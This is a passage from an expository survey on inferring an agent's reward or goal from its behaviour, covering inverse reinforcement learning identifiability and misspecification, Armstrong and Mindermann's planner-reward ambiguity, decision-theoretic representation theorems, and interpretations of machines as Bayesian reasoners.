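Having to know the discount factors is a real restriction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) reports a toy problem with two experts in which every assumed pair of discount factors led to a unique reward, up to a constant, that reproduced both policies. The uniqueness of a reward therefore did not show that it was correct, and about 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks.

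Passing the rank test also does not guarantee that an observer with only a sample of behaviour will recover a reward close to the true one. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a case with two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions do not affect where it goes. In the second, one action in one state has a very slight effect. This satisfies the rank condition, but the experts in both environments act almost at random, and a reward with the opposite sign fits their behaviour almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions matter, that reward produces poor behaviour. They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with angles that measure how different two environments are. If the angles are large enough and the reward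 fits both experts closely enough, they can guarantee good performance under any dynamics. With a single expert, their guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's negative result, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of rewards and do not let them depend on the successor state.

### Experiments designed by the observer

An observer who can build environments can create informative ones instead of waiting for them. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who can rearrange a mouse's maze to learn what motivates it. They separate two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards are equivalent in every possible environment because they differ only by positive scaling or an added constant, and Amin and Singh regard these as one reward in different units. Other rewards produce the same behaviour in the environments tried so far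 but would produce different behaviour elsewhere, so a suitable experiment can tell them apart.

Suppose the mouse values cheese at 1 and nothing at 0, and the psychologist wants to know the value of a crumb. The mouse chooses between a certain crumb and a gamble that gives cheese half the time. If it takes the crumb, the crumb is worth at least 0.5, and the next gamble can offer cheese three-quarters of the time. Each choice halves the remaining range of possible values. An environment can also offer such a choice in every state at once. Amin and Singh prove that the number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

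This result assumes that the agent is optimal, that its reward depends only on the state reached, and that the observer can choose any dynamics. The agent doesn't have to make informative mistakes, because the observer varies the gamble instead. When the observer can use only a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh show that choosing the most informative one at each step works nearly as well as the best strategy. No experiment can rule out a reward of zero in every state, so they require the method to succeed only when the true reward is not constant.

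Comparisons are another source of evidence if the agent is a person or a program that can express preferences. Between a step spent in L and a step spent in R, an agent with the original reward from the two-state example would prefer R (1 against 0), while an agent with the shaped reward would prefer L (0 against −1). Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can identify the rewards of all possible steps, but only if the comparisons contain the right kind of random error, which shows how strong each preference is. Comparisons without error give only the order.

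### Using an inferred reward somewhere new

People often look for an agent's true reward because they want to predict what the agent will do after something changes. Economists face this problem when they ask how investors would respond to a new tax on trading. A record of past trades is not enough, because the tax would lead investors to change the policy that produced those trades.

Sometimes the observer has to act without any further data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they then choose among the rewards that fit. Some pick any of these rewards. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across them. A third approach minimises the average loss, which requires a weight for each reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards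 between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They propose weights that treat all policies the expert might show equally. These weights are simple to act on, because a policy's value is linear in the reward, so the policy with the best average value is also optimal for the average reward. This is a sensible way to decide under ambiguity, but it provides no evidence about which reward the expert has.

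Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select one reward by adding an assumption, called an anchor, about the average reward in each state, such as that a particular action always has zero reward. They then use data from the old and new environments together to estimate the best policy for the new one, and they confirm in a simulator of sepsis treatment that this can reduce errors compared with estimating the reward first. However, better estimation cannot correct a wrong anchor. In the two-state example, assuming that staying always has zero reward changes the rewards to 2 for moving to R, −2 for moving to L and 0 for staying. At γ = 0.9, R is still the better action, but by only 0.2 instead of 1. A maximum-causal-entropy agent with β = 1 would choose R 73% of the time, but the anchored reward predicts 55%.

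An observer who can collect more demonstrations may also be able to choose which environments to collect them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method, with guarantees, for choosing from a fixed list of environments. The method first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly collects demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The loss from using the inferred reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In an environment outside the list, some further loss may remain however many demonstrations are collected, because behaviour there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals.

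Villin and colleagues tested the method on 100 random mazes with rewards in three goal squares. A version that skipped the first stage needed 20 demonstrations to match the accuracy of going through the mazes in turn with 100 demonstrations. This version often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In such a maze the expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach all have the same reward.

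In another test, the researchers generated a varied set of ten environments and measured the worst loss across 1,000 unseen ones after 100 demonstrations. The loss was 0.13 for the reward learned by active selection without the first stage, 0.20 for the one learned by taking the environments in turn, and 0.24 for one learned in a single environment. Copying the expert's policy from a single environment, without inferring a reward, gave a loss of 0.20. In this test, a reward inferred from one environment therefore transferred worse than the policy itself, contrary to a common argument for inferring rewards, which is that they transfer better than policies.

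These guarantees cover small worlds with a finite number of states and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They also assume the expert follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with a known β. If the assumed β is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

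## Telling a program's goal apart from its competence

An observer can infer a reward from behaviour only by assuming something about how well the agent pursues it, and with real agents this is often in doubt. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier. But an observer who allows only for random slips cannot rule out that the student overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

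### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the behavioural model as a second unknown alongside the reward function. They call this model the planner. It maps a reward function to a policy, so it covers all of an agent's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy, and wants to find the right pair.

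Armstrong and Mindermann work with deterministic policies, so suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese if there is any and goes left if there is none. Four pairs that fit this behavior have very different implications for anyone who wants to help the mouse. In the first two rows, the mouse goes left when its options are tied.

| Planner | Reward | How to help the mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for reaching cheese, 0 otherwise | Bring cheese |
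| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for reaching cheese, 0 otherwise | Take the cheese away |
| Fixed habits: makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing makes any difference |
| Rational | 1 for exactly the moves the mouse makes, 0 for any other | It needs no help |

The 0.8 mouse also fits this framework if the random number it draws counts as part of its input. Its natural planner takes the best action when the number is below 0.8 and the worst action otherwise. A reward for exactly the moves the mouse makes would then also reward its slips.

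These four pairs are only a few of the possible ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that returns the given policy for every reward. The mouse's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting cheese, wanting crumbs or having any other goal.

Observing the agent in more environments can narrow down its reward when the behavioural model is known, but it cannot distinguish the first two rows of the table. The worst action according to −R is always the best according to R, so the anti-rational mouse would behave exactly like the rational one in any maze.

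A helper who does not know which reward is right can end up with high regret, which is the gap between the reward its policy gets and the most that any policy could get. Suppose the mouse's reward is either 1 with cheese and −1 without it, or the reverse. A helper who always brings cheese risks a regret of 2. One who decides by tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 in both cases, and no other plan has a lower worst-case expected regret. More generally, whatever the helper does, the regret is at least half the maximum possible for some reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals.

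### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Ronny Fernandez's complaint about trivial goals was that they contain a full copy of the policy. One might therefore expect Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, to exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, which is called its Kolmogorov complexity. They call the last two rows of the table "degenerate" pairs, along with a third pair in which an anti-rational mouse loses a point for exactly the moves it makes. Their argument has three steps:

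1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying the planner to the reward, which takes only a few lines of code. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any compatible pair.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair from it in a few more lines, for example by writing a planner that always returns the policy and adding a reward of zero.
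3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest compatible pair.

A full copy of the policy adds so little because any pair that reproduces the policy must already contain all the policy's information. Reversing the goal also adds little. To turn the rational mouse that likes cheese into the anti-rational mouse that hates it, a programmer only has to replace "highest" with "lowest" and 1 with −1.

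Even though the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair, a simplicity prior could still strongly favour the intended pair over them if the intended pair were the simplest. A typical simplicity prior halves the probability of a description for every extra bit, so a pair that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less probable. Armstrong and Mindermann must therefore also claim that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pair. They offer this as a conjecture, supported by informal arguments.

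One of these arguments is that human biases are intricate. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A pair that matches human judgements about rationality has to specify the size of every such bias. But this shows only that the intended pair is long. It might still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour, which is intricate too.

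A better argument compares what the pairs imply about mistakes. The intended pair determines how far a person's behaviour falls short of the best in every situation, while the degenerate pairs make this shortfall zero or constant. Unless there is a simple way to calculate the shortfalls from the policy, the intended pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. Nobody has found a simple way, and people disagree about which choices are rational, sometimes even with their own earlier judgements. One reviewer of an earlier version, in reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018), called this premise strong and unjustified but found it convincing after reading the reply. The same reviewer wanted an upper limit on the "slight" differences in length, without which the result establishes little.

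The conjecture is less plausible for some programs than for people. The shortest program that plays exactly like a given chess engine may well consist of a search procedure and the goal of winning. Simplicity would then favour this intended pair over the degenerate ones, but would still give little reason to prefer the pair to a player that wants to lose and always chooses the worst move for losing.

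All of these comparisons depend on the programming language. In a language that abbreviates the intended pair to a single 0, that pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, have short programs, as they do in ordinary programming languages. The intended pair might also be short in a language with a built-in theory of human psychology, but choosing that language would already involve making assumptions about what people want.

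They also require a pair to reproduce the whole policy exactly, but allowing approximate descriptions would not put degenerate pairs at a disadvantage. The predictions of an approximate description form a policy of their own, and the same three steps give degenerate pairs for that policy that are about as short as the description. For example, the goal of winning predicts most of a mediocre chess program's moves, and a degenerate pair can match those predictions without copying every blunder.

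Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not exclude the mouse with fixed habits, because its planner runs about as fast as the policy. Penalising complexity only in the reward favours a reward of zero, and penalising it only in the planner favours the rational mouse that is rewarded for exactly its own moves.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

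Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a mistake or which goals are likely, and that observation alone cannot provide them. People often agree when they judge one another's preferences, so they must share some assumptions of this kind.

One such assumption is a limit on how badly the agent performs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a stated limit for each demonstrator and finds all the rewards under which that demonstrator stays within it. According to the paper, this recovers the rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator if either the behaviour is close to optimal or the demonstrations cover enough situations.

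For the 0.8 mouse, such a limit rules out some goals but not others. If the mouse likes cheese, its expected utility is 0.6 out of a possible 1, a shortfall of 0.4. If it hates cheese equally strongly, its expected utility is −0.6, a shortfall of 1.6. A limit of 0.5 therefore rules out hatred this strong. It still allows hatred a quarter as strong, which gives a shortfall of 0.4, and complete indifference, which gives a shortfall of zero.

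Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of assuming a particular bias. Their neural network takes an environment description and a reward, and outputs a policy. They first trained it on tasks where they knew the agent's reward, so that it would learn the agent's biases. Then they kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward in each new task until the network's output matched the agent's behaviour.

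This method still requires the agent to plan the same way in similar tasks and the observer to know its reward in some of them. If the observer knows that the mouse likes cheese in one maze and sees it go to the cheese there, the anti-rational planner no longer fits its behavior. In a second version, Shah and colleagues used no known rewards and instead assumed that the agent was close to optimal.

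They tested both versions on simulated agents in small grids. Some agents gave too much weight to immediate rewards, some misjudged probabilities, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned much less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning. More accurate networks could reduce this problem, but they would not remove the need for assumptions.

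A known bias can even help the observer infer the reward. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whatever their reward, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one is larger. Observers can also influence how much care a demonstrator takes. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot asks a person for new demonstrations that focus on particular features of a task. The method then assumes high rationality for those features and low rationality for the others, whereas standard methods assume that all demonstrations are equally informative.

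Evidence other than behaviour can also separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Bob has been playing confidently, but only one pair of cards would beat Alice's hand. Two exactly opposite rewards could explain her call. Alice may want money and have worked out that Bob probably does not hold those cards, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them.

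If Alice were a program, its code might settle the question. One version would estimate the chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. However, a reader would have to be confident that a variable called "probability of winning" really represents that probability.

### When the assumed competence is wrong

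Most researchers choose a behavioural model and accept that it is only roughly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which errors in this choice are harmless. The observer infers a reward that would explain the agent's policy if the assumed model were correct. The error is harmless if this reward always gives the same best policies as the true reward or, under a stricter definition, the same ranking of all policies.

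| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-causal-entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

A wrong β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the reward. From the 0.8 mouse's behaviour, an observer who assumes β = 1 infers that getting the cheese is worth 1.39 more than missing it, and one who assumes β = 2 infers 0.69. Other wrong assumptions about how the mouse chooses can make the inferred reward partly wrong. Suppose a mouse values cheese at 1, a crumb at 0.5 and nothing at 0, but is clumsy with crumbs, so it chooses cheese 60% of the time, nothing 30% and a crumb 10%. A Boltzmann observer wrongly infers that a crumb is worse than nothing,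 but still correctly infers that cheese is best. An anti-rational mouse takes the best action least often, so this observer would infer that the best action is the worst.

None of the three models is robust to an error about the discount factor or the environment's dynamics, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even an arbitrarily small error of this kind can have a large effect, although in 2022 they had expected small errors to have small effects. On their 0-to-1 scale of how differently two rewards rank policies, the inferred reward can be 0.5 or more away from the true one. A reward chosen at random would almost always be about 0.5 away.

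In the world of L and R, suppose the agent gets 1 for each step that ends in R and has a discount factor of 0.5, but the observer assumes 0.51. Under that assumption, the agent's behaviour fits a reward of −101 for moving from L to R, 99 for staying in R, 200 for moving back to L and 0 for staying there. At the agent's real discount factor, however, this reward makes it best to go to L and stay. The simple reward of 1 for ending in R also fits the behaviour, so the observer goes wrong only by choosing the extreme reward.

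Skalse and Abate illustrate errors about the dynamics with a grid that has a slippery floor. An agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose its reward is −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal. Trying to go right earns an average reward of 1, so the agent may well keep doing it. An observer who believes the floor is firm will conclude that the agent likes moving straight right, when it dislikes that move.

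Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred goal. Suppose a mouse cares only slightly about cheese and moves towards it 51% of the time. In 100 trials, it has a 38% chance of doing so fewer than 50 times, and a Boltzmann observer would then infer that it dislikes cheese. Requiring rewards to be large does not solve the problem, because shaping can make a reward larger without changing behaviour.

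An observer can avoid some of these worst cases by restricting the rewards under consideration. For example, if only one transition between states can have a nonzero reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best, so a wrong guess about it is harmless. But this works only if the true reward is in the restricted set. Skalse and Abate also describe a 2021 experimental study in which Chan and colleagues tried many models of human behaviour from psychology. The study found that wrong models could lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that more accurate models could reduce these errors.

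## Telling a program's goal apart from its beliefs

An observer who knows how competently a program acts may still not know what it believes about its surroundings. Suppose a mouse faces two doors, with cheese behind one of them, and picks the left door. It may think the cheese is probably on the left. Or it may think both sides are equally likely, but care more about getting the cheese when it is on the left. Decision theorists have long asked how much the preferences of an agent that makes no mistakes reveal about its beliefs and its goal.

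### What preferences determine

The main tools are representation theorems. Each theorem gives conditions on preferences under which an agent ranks its options as if by expected utility. Its uniqueness clause describes every combination of beliefs and utilities that would produce the same ranking.

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities in each lottery are given, so the observer has no beliefs to infer. Preferences then determine the utility function except for its scale and zero point, which don't affect the ranking. If cheese is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, a mouse that is indifferent between a guaranteed crumb and a 30% chance of cheese must value the crumb at 0.3.

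Programs rarely face lotteries with stated odds, but the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem in 1954 that doesn't require them. His agent chooses between acts, each of which has an outcome in every possible state of the world. For example, taking the left door leads to cheese if the cheese is on the left and to nothing if it is on the right. Savage derived a utility function and exactly one probability for each event from the agent's preferences between all such acts. The utility function is again unique except for scale and origin. An observer could apparently work out both the agent's beliefs and its goals from its choices alone.

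However, the probabilities are unique only if an outcome is worth the same in every state. The table compares two mice. The first thinks the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, and values cheese at 1 and a crumb at 0.3 wherever the cheese is. The second thinks the two sides are equally likely, but its utilities are 1.6 times the first mouse's if the cheese is on the left and 0.4 times the first mouse's if it is on the right.

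| Act | Beliefs 0.8 and 0.2, same utilities in both states | Beliefs 0.5 and 0.5, utilities × 1.6 or × 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 |
| Right door | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Certain crumb | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.3 |

The two mice rank every act the same way, because each factor is the old probability divided by the new one (0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6). *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives the general formula, which works for any new probabilities that are above zero wherever the old ones were. Even a probability of zero is open to doubt, because an agent that ignores a state may think it impossible or may not care what happens in it.

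Savage's axioms rule out some state-dependent utility. For example, a mouse that satisfies them cannot prefer cheese to crumbs when the cheese is on the left and crumbs to cheese when it is on the right. But the axioms allow the mouse's preference for cheese over crumbs to be stronger in one state than in the other. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, infinitely many probability measures therefore fit the same preferences, and no choice could test whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs.

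The assumption that outcomes are worth the same in every state can be ambiguous, as the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between getting $1 only in the first case and getting $1 only in the second. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader in both cases, the trader must think them equally likely. But the same payoffs in yen are 100 in the first case and 150 in the second. If a yen is worth the same to the trader in both cases, and value is proportional to the amount, the trader's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An observer cannot tell from the trader's choices which currency keeps its value.

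Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed a theory with a still weaker uniqueness clause. Their agent ranks propositions, including those about its own acts, by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. Suppose a mouse expects either cheese, worth 1, or a cat, worth −1, with equal probability. Multiplying each probability by 1 + 0.5 × utility gives 0.75 for the cheese and 0.25 for the cat. Dividing each utility by the same factor gives 0.67 and −2. The new mouse thinks cheese is more likely and dreads the cat more, but it ranks all propositions in the same order. The probabilities are unique only if the utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any such change would then make some probability negative.

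### Which differences are real

Some rival descriptions may differ only in notation. *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000) points out that preferences which fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose we replace every probability p with 9p + 1, so that impossibility is 1 and certainty is 10. The first mouse's beliefs of 0.8 and 0.2 become 8.2 and 2.8, which add up to 11 instead of 10. If the mouse now multiplies each utility by the new number and then subtracts the utility, the left door scores 8.2 × 1 − 1 = 7.2, which is nine times its expected utility. Every other act also scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking does not change.

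Zynda concluded that an agent's degrees of belief need not be probabilities, even if its preferences can be represented with probabilities. Representation theorems alone justify ascribing probabilities to the agent only if the ascriptions are purely qualitative or are not meant to describe anything real. Treating one representation as the true one requires a further argument, such as one from simplicity.

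*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* defends the realist answer that degrees of belief are real and help to cause preferences. People can still write the same belief in different notations, just as they can write the same length in metres or on a logarithmic scale. Two descriptions are equivalent if one fixed rule converts each belief in the first into the matching belief in the second, and another fixed rule does the same for the utilities. The description that uses a scale from 1 to 10 is equivalent to the original in this sense. The mouse with equal beliefs really does have different beliefs and a different goal, because no fixed rule can turn a utility of 1 for cheese into both 1.6 and 0.4.

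A different attitude to risk can also account for the same choices. Suppose a second mouse has degrees of belief of 0.64 and 0.04, the squares of the first mouse's 0.8 and 0.2, but gives each chance of a prize a weight equal to its square root. It makes the same choices as the first mouse, and on the usual reading it is less confident but keener on gambles. One could also read its beliefs and risk attitude together as a more detailed description of what the 0.8 describes coarsely.

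Those who think probabilities and utilities only summarise preferences will count all these descriptions as the same. An interpretationist could instead prefer descriptions with constant utilities because they are simpler. The trader's case makes that preference harder to defend, because utilities that are constant in dollars vary in yen.

### Beliefs that change as a program runs

For most programs, the observer has no ranking of acts, so McGregor and colleagues start from behaviour. Behaviour over time provides extra evidence, because an agent's beliefs should change in an orderly way as it receives inputs.

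This does not separate the two mice at the doors. Suppose both notice a smell that is twice as likely if the cheese is on the right. By Bayes' rule, the first mouse's probability for the left falls from 0.8 to 2/3, and the second mouse's falls from 0.5 to 1/3. To the first mouse, the left door is now worth 2/3 and the right door 1/3. To the second, the left door is worth 1/3 × 1.6 = 0.53 and the right door 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.27. Both mice now value the left door exactly twice as much as the right, and any other evidence about the cheese would also change this ratio equally for both.

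McGregor and colleagues prove that an optimal program always has at least one teleo-environment attribution that changes by a definite rule. If a policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, then after any possible sequence of actions and inputs, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update, called value-laden filtering, uses Bayes' rule to condition on the actions and inputs and on the assumption that success has not yet occurred. This assumption applies even though the program never receives the success signal, and even if it has already succeeded.

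McGregor and colleagues explain the reason with an example in which a program's goal is to succeed at least once. On its first step, the program either succeeds and enters environment X, with probability 0.9, or fails and enters environment Y. Its inputs are the same in both. On the next step, action A leads to success in X and action B leads to success in Y. An optimal program chooses B, because it has already succeeded if it is in X and will succeed now if it is in Y. Choosing A would give only a 0.9 probability of succeeding at least once. The program therefore acts as if it were sure that it was in Y. An observer who applied Bayes' rule only to the inputs would put the probability of X at 0.9 and expect a program trying to succeed to choose A.

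Another attribution keeps ordinary Bayesian updating. McGregor and colleagues change the teleo-environment so that success can occur only once, which leaves every policy's probability of success unchanged. The program then believes it is probably in X, but has nothing left to gain there. In this extreme case of the trade-off between beliefs and stakes, the same behaviour fits both a program that is certain it is in Y and one that thinks it is probably in X but has a stake only in Y.

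The guarantee can fail for programs with limited memory. The absent-minded driver, who wants to take the second exit but cannot count exits, does best by continuing with probability 1/2 at each one. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the updated goal is to leave at the next. The best policy for that goal is to leave for certain, but the driver still continues half the time. Value-laden filtering remains valid for a limited class of policies if an agent could follow any policy in the class until a particular history occurs and then switch to any other. The driver cannot do this, because switching requires remembering the history.

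### Reading beliefs from internal states

An observer who can see inside a program has more evidence than one who sees only its behavior. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, consider a machine with internal states and a rule for how each input changes them. The observer proposes a model of a hidden world that produces the inputs, and an interpretation map that assigns each internal state a belief about that world. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

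One of their examples is a machine that receives heads or tails and stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two coins is producing its inputs. Suppose the first coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them. If the odds start even, a stored difference of 2 means odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8 that the first coin is producing the inputs. But the observer can also interpret the same machine as distinguishing coins that land heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time. Each head then triples the odds, so a difference of 2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. The observer is equally free to choose different starting odds, which would also change the probability.

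Consistency does rule out some interpretations. If a machine with finitely many states can move from any state to any other on any input, the only interpretations that fit it are trivial ones, which assign the same belief to every state. Whichever state the machine moves to after an input must carry the updated belief, so if it can move to any state, every state must carry that belief. The test is fragile because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Random faults that could turn any memory state into any other, even once in a trillion steps, would leave a computer with only trivial interpretations, although it would behave almost exactly as before. A definition that allowed approximate updating might avoid this, but Virgo and colleagues leave that to future work.

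Consistent beliefs can also be false. If someone feeds the coin machine strictly alternating heads and tails, an observer can still interpret it as believing that the tosses are independent. An interpretation may treat some inputs as impossible, and if one of them arrives anyway, the machine's next beliefs can be anything.

Biehl and Virgo (2022) add actions and goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (partially observable Markov decision processes). The observer now proposes hidden states, a rule for how actions change them, and a reward function. The machine's beliefs must update consistently, and the action it takes in each of its own states must be optimal for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo assume that the observer knows the machine's dynamics completely, and ask only whether the description is compatible with those dynamics, whereas Dennett asks whether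 it predicts behaviour better than a physical description.

They show that such machines exist by building one from a decision problem that Edward Sondik solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states. From 0, the machine moves to 0.25 or 0.67 depending on the input, as Bayes' rule requires. It takes one action when the number is below about 0.12 and the other when it is above.

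These conditions still do not separate beliefs from goals. Suppose the coin machine also names a coin on every step. It names the mostly-heads coin unless tails are at least two ahead, in which case it names the other. If one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, this is optimal for a machine that starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the mostly-heads coin and gets the same reward for naming either coin correctly. It is also optimal for a machine that starts with even odds but gets three times the reward for correctly naming the mostly-heads coin. Both interpretations update by Bayes' rule and prescribe the action the machine takes in every state, so knowing all its states does not help to choose between them. Virgo and colleagues suggest that facts outside the machine might help, such as which interpretation its designer intended.

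### Models that every good regulator has

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that nothing can regulate a system well without being a model of it. If good regulation also required beliefs, a program's success would show that it has some picture of its surroundings. But their theorem covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", and researchers have since built many simple robots that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects a related idea in control theory with interpretation maps, but requires a controller that can fully observe what it controls. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) drops that requirement and proves that an observer can interpret any deterministic system that keeps itself or its environment within set limits as having beliefs about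 the environment. These beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, and they may lose information over time as long as they never exclude the truth.

A thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees illustrates the proof. The room warms by one degree per step while the boiler is on and cools by one while it is off. The thermostat switches the boiler off at 24 degrees and on at 20. The observer picks a set of combinations of thermostat state and temperature that the system never leaves after entering. The thermostat's belief in each state is then the range of temperatures that the set pairs with that state. One such set gives the belief "between 19 and 23" when the boiler is on and "between 21 and 25" when it is off. A smaller set gives 20 to 23 when it is on and 21 to 24 when it is off. The beliefs from both sets update consistently and always imply that the room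 is between 19 and 25 degrees.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which holds a door open but has no internal state that can change. Its attributed belief never changes, so the interpretation is trivial, like the one Dennett gave his lectern. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs change with every clue. They suspect the difference depends on how closely a system's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they have no measure of this yet.

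## When equally good goal descriptions predict different behaviour

Ambiguity between two goal descriptions matters to an observer if and only if the descriptions predict different actions in at least one situation the observer cares about. In the world of L and R, the ambiguity between the two rewards doesn't matter to someone who will only deal with the agent when its discount factor is 0.5, but it does matter to someone who may deal with it at 0.9.

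*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) draws this line for single situations, which it calls levels. Suppose a designer wants a mouse to find the cheese in a maze, and the rival goal is to reach the top left corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese. This is true if the cheese is in the corner or on the only route to it. In the second case, a mouse that stopped at the cheese would not reach the corner, but the definition ignores this because the designer only wants to know whether heading for the corner could make the mouse miss the cheese. In a "distinguishing" level, it could. A designer could watch a mouse behave perfectly in a thousand non-distinguishing levels and still not know which goal it was pursuing.

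### A known goal and an unknown world model

Two descriptions can ascribe the same goal to an agent and still predict different behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an observer who knows an agent's utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and knows that the agent takes whichever decision has the highest expected utility according to its world model. The agent is "grounded", meaning its world model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer watched it. The observer knows these effects too, and wants to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

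The world model is a structural causal model, which has a rule for calculating each variable from other variables and hidden factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules, for example with a fixed value, and leaves the rest unchanged. The model can therefore be used to predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried. Two models can give the same predictions for everything observed so far but different predictions for these untried interventions.

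An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative is better according to every world model that fits the observations. An agent is *weakly predictable* after a change if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. When there are only two decisions, these conditions are the same.

Bellot and colleagues' first theorem gives the exact condition for weak predictability when the change fixes a variable Z at a value z. Let P_a(z) be the probability that Z would have had this value anyway when the agent takes decision a, and let E_a[Y | z] be the average utility in those cases. If the agent learns nothing else before deciding, the observer can rule out decision b if and only if some alternative a satisfies

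P_a(z) · E_a[Y | z] > P_b(z) · E_b[Y | z] + 1 − P_b(z)

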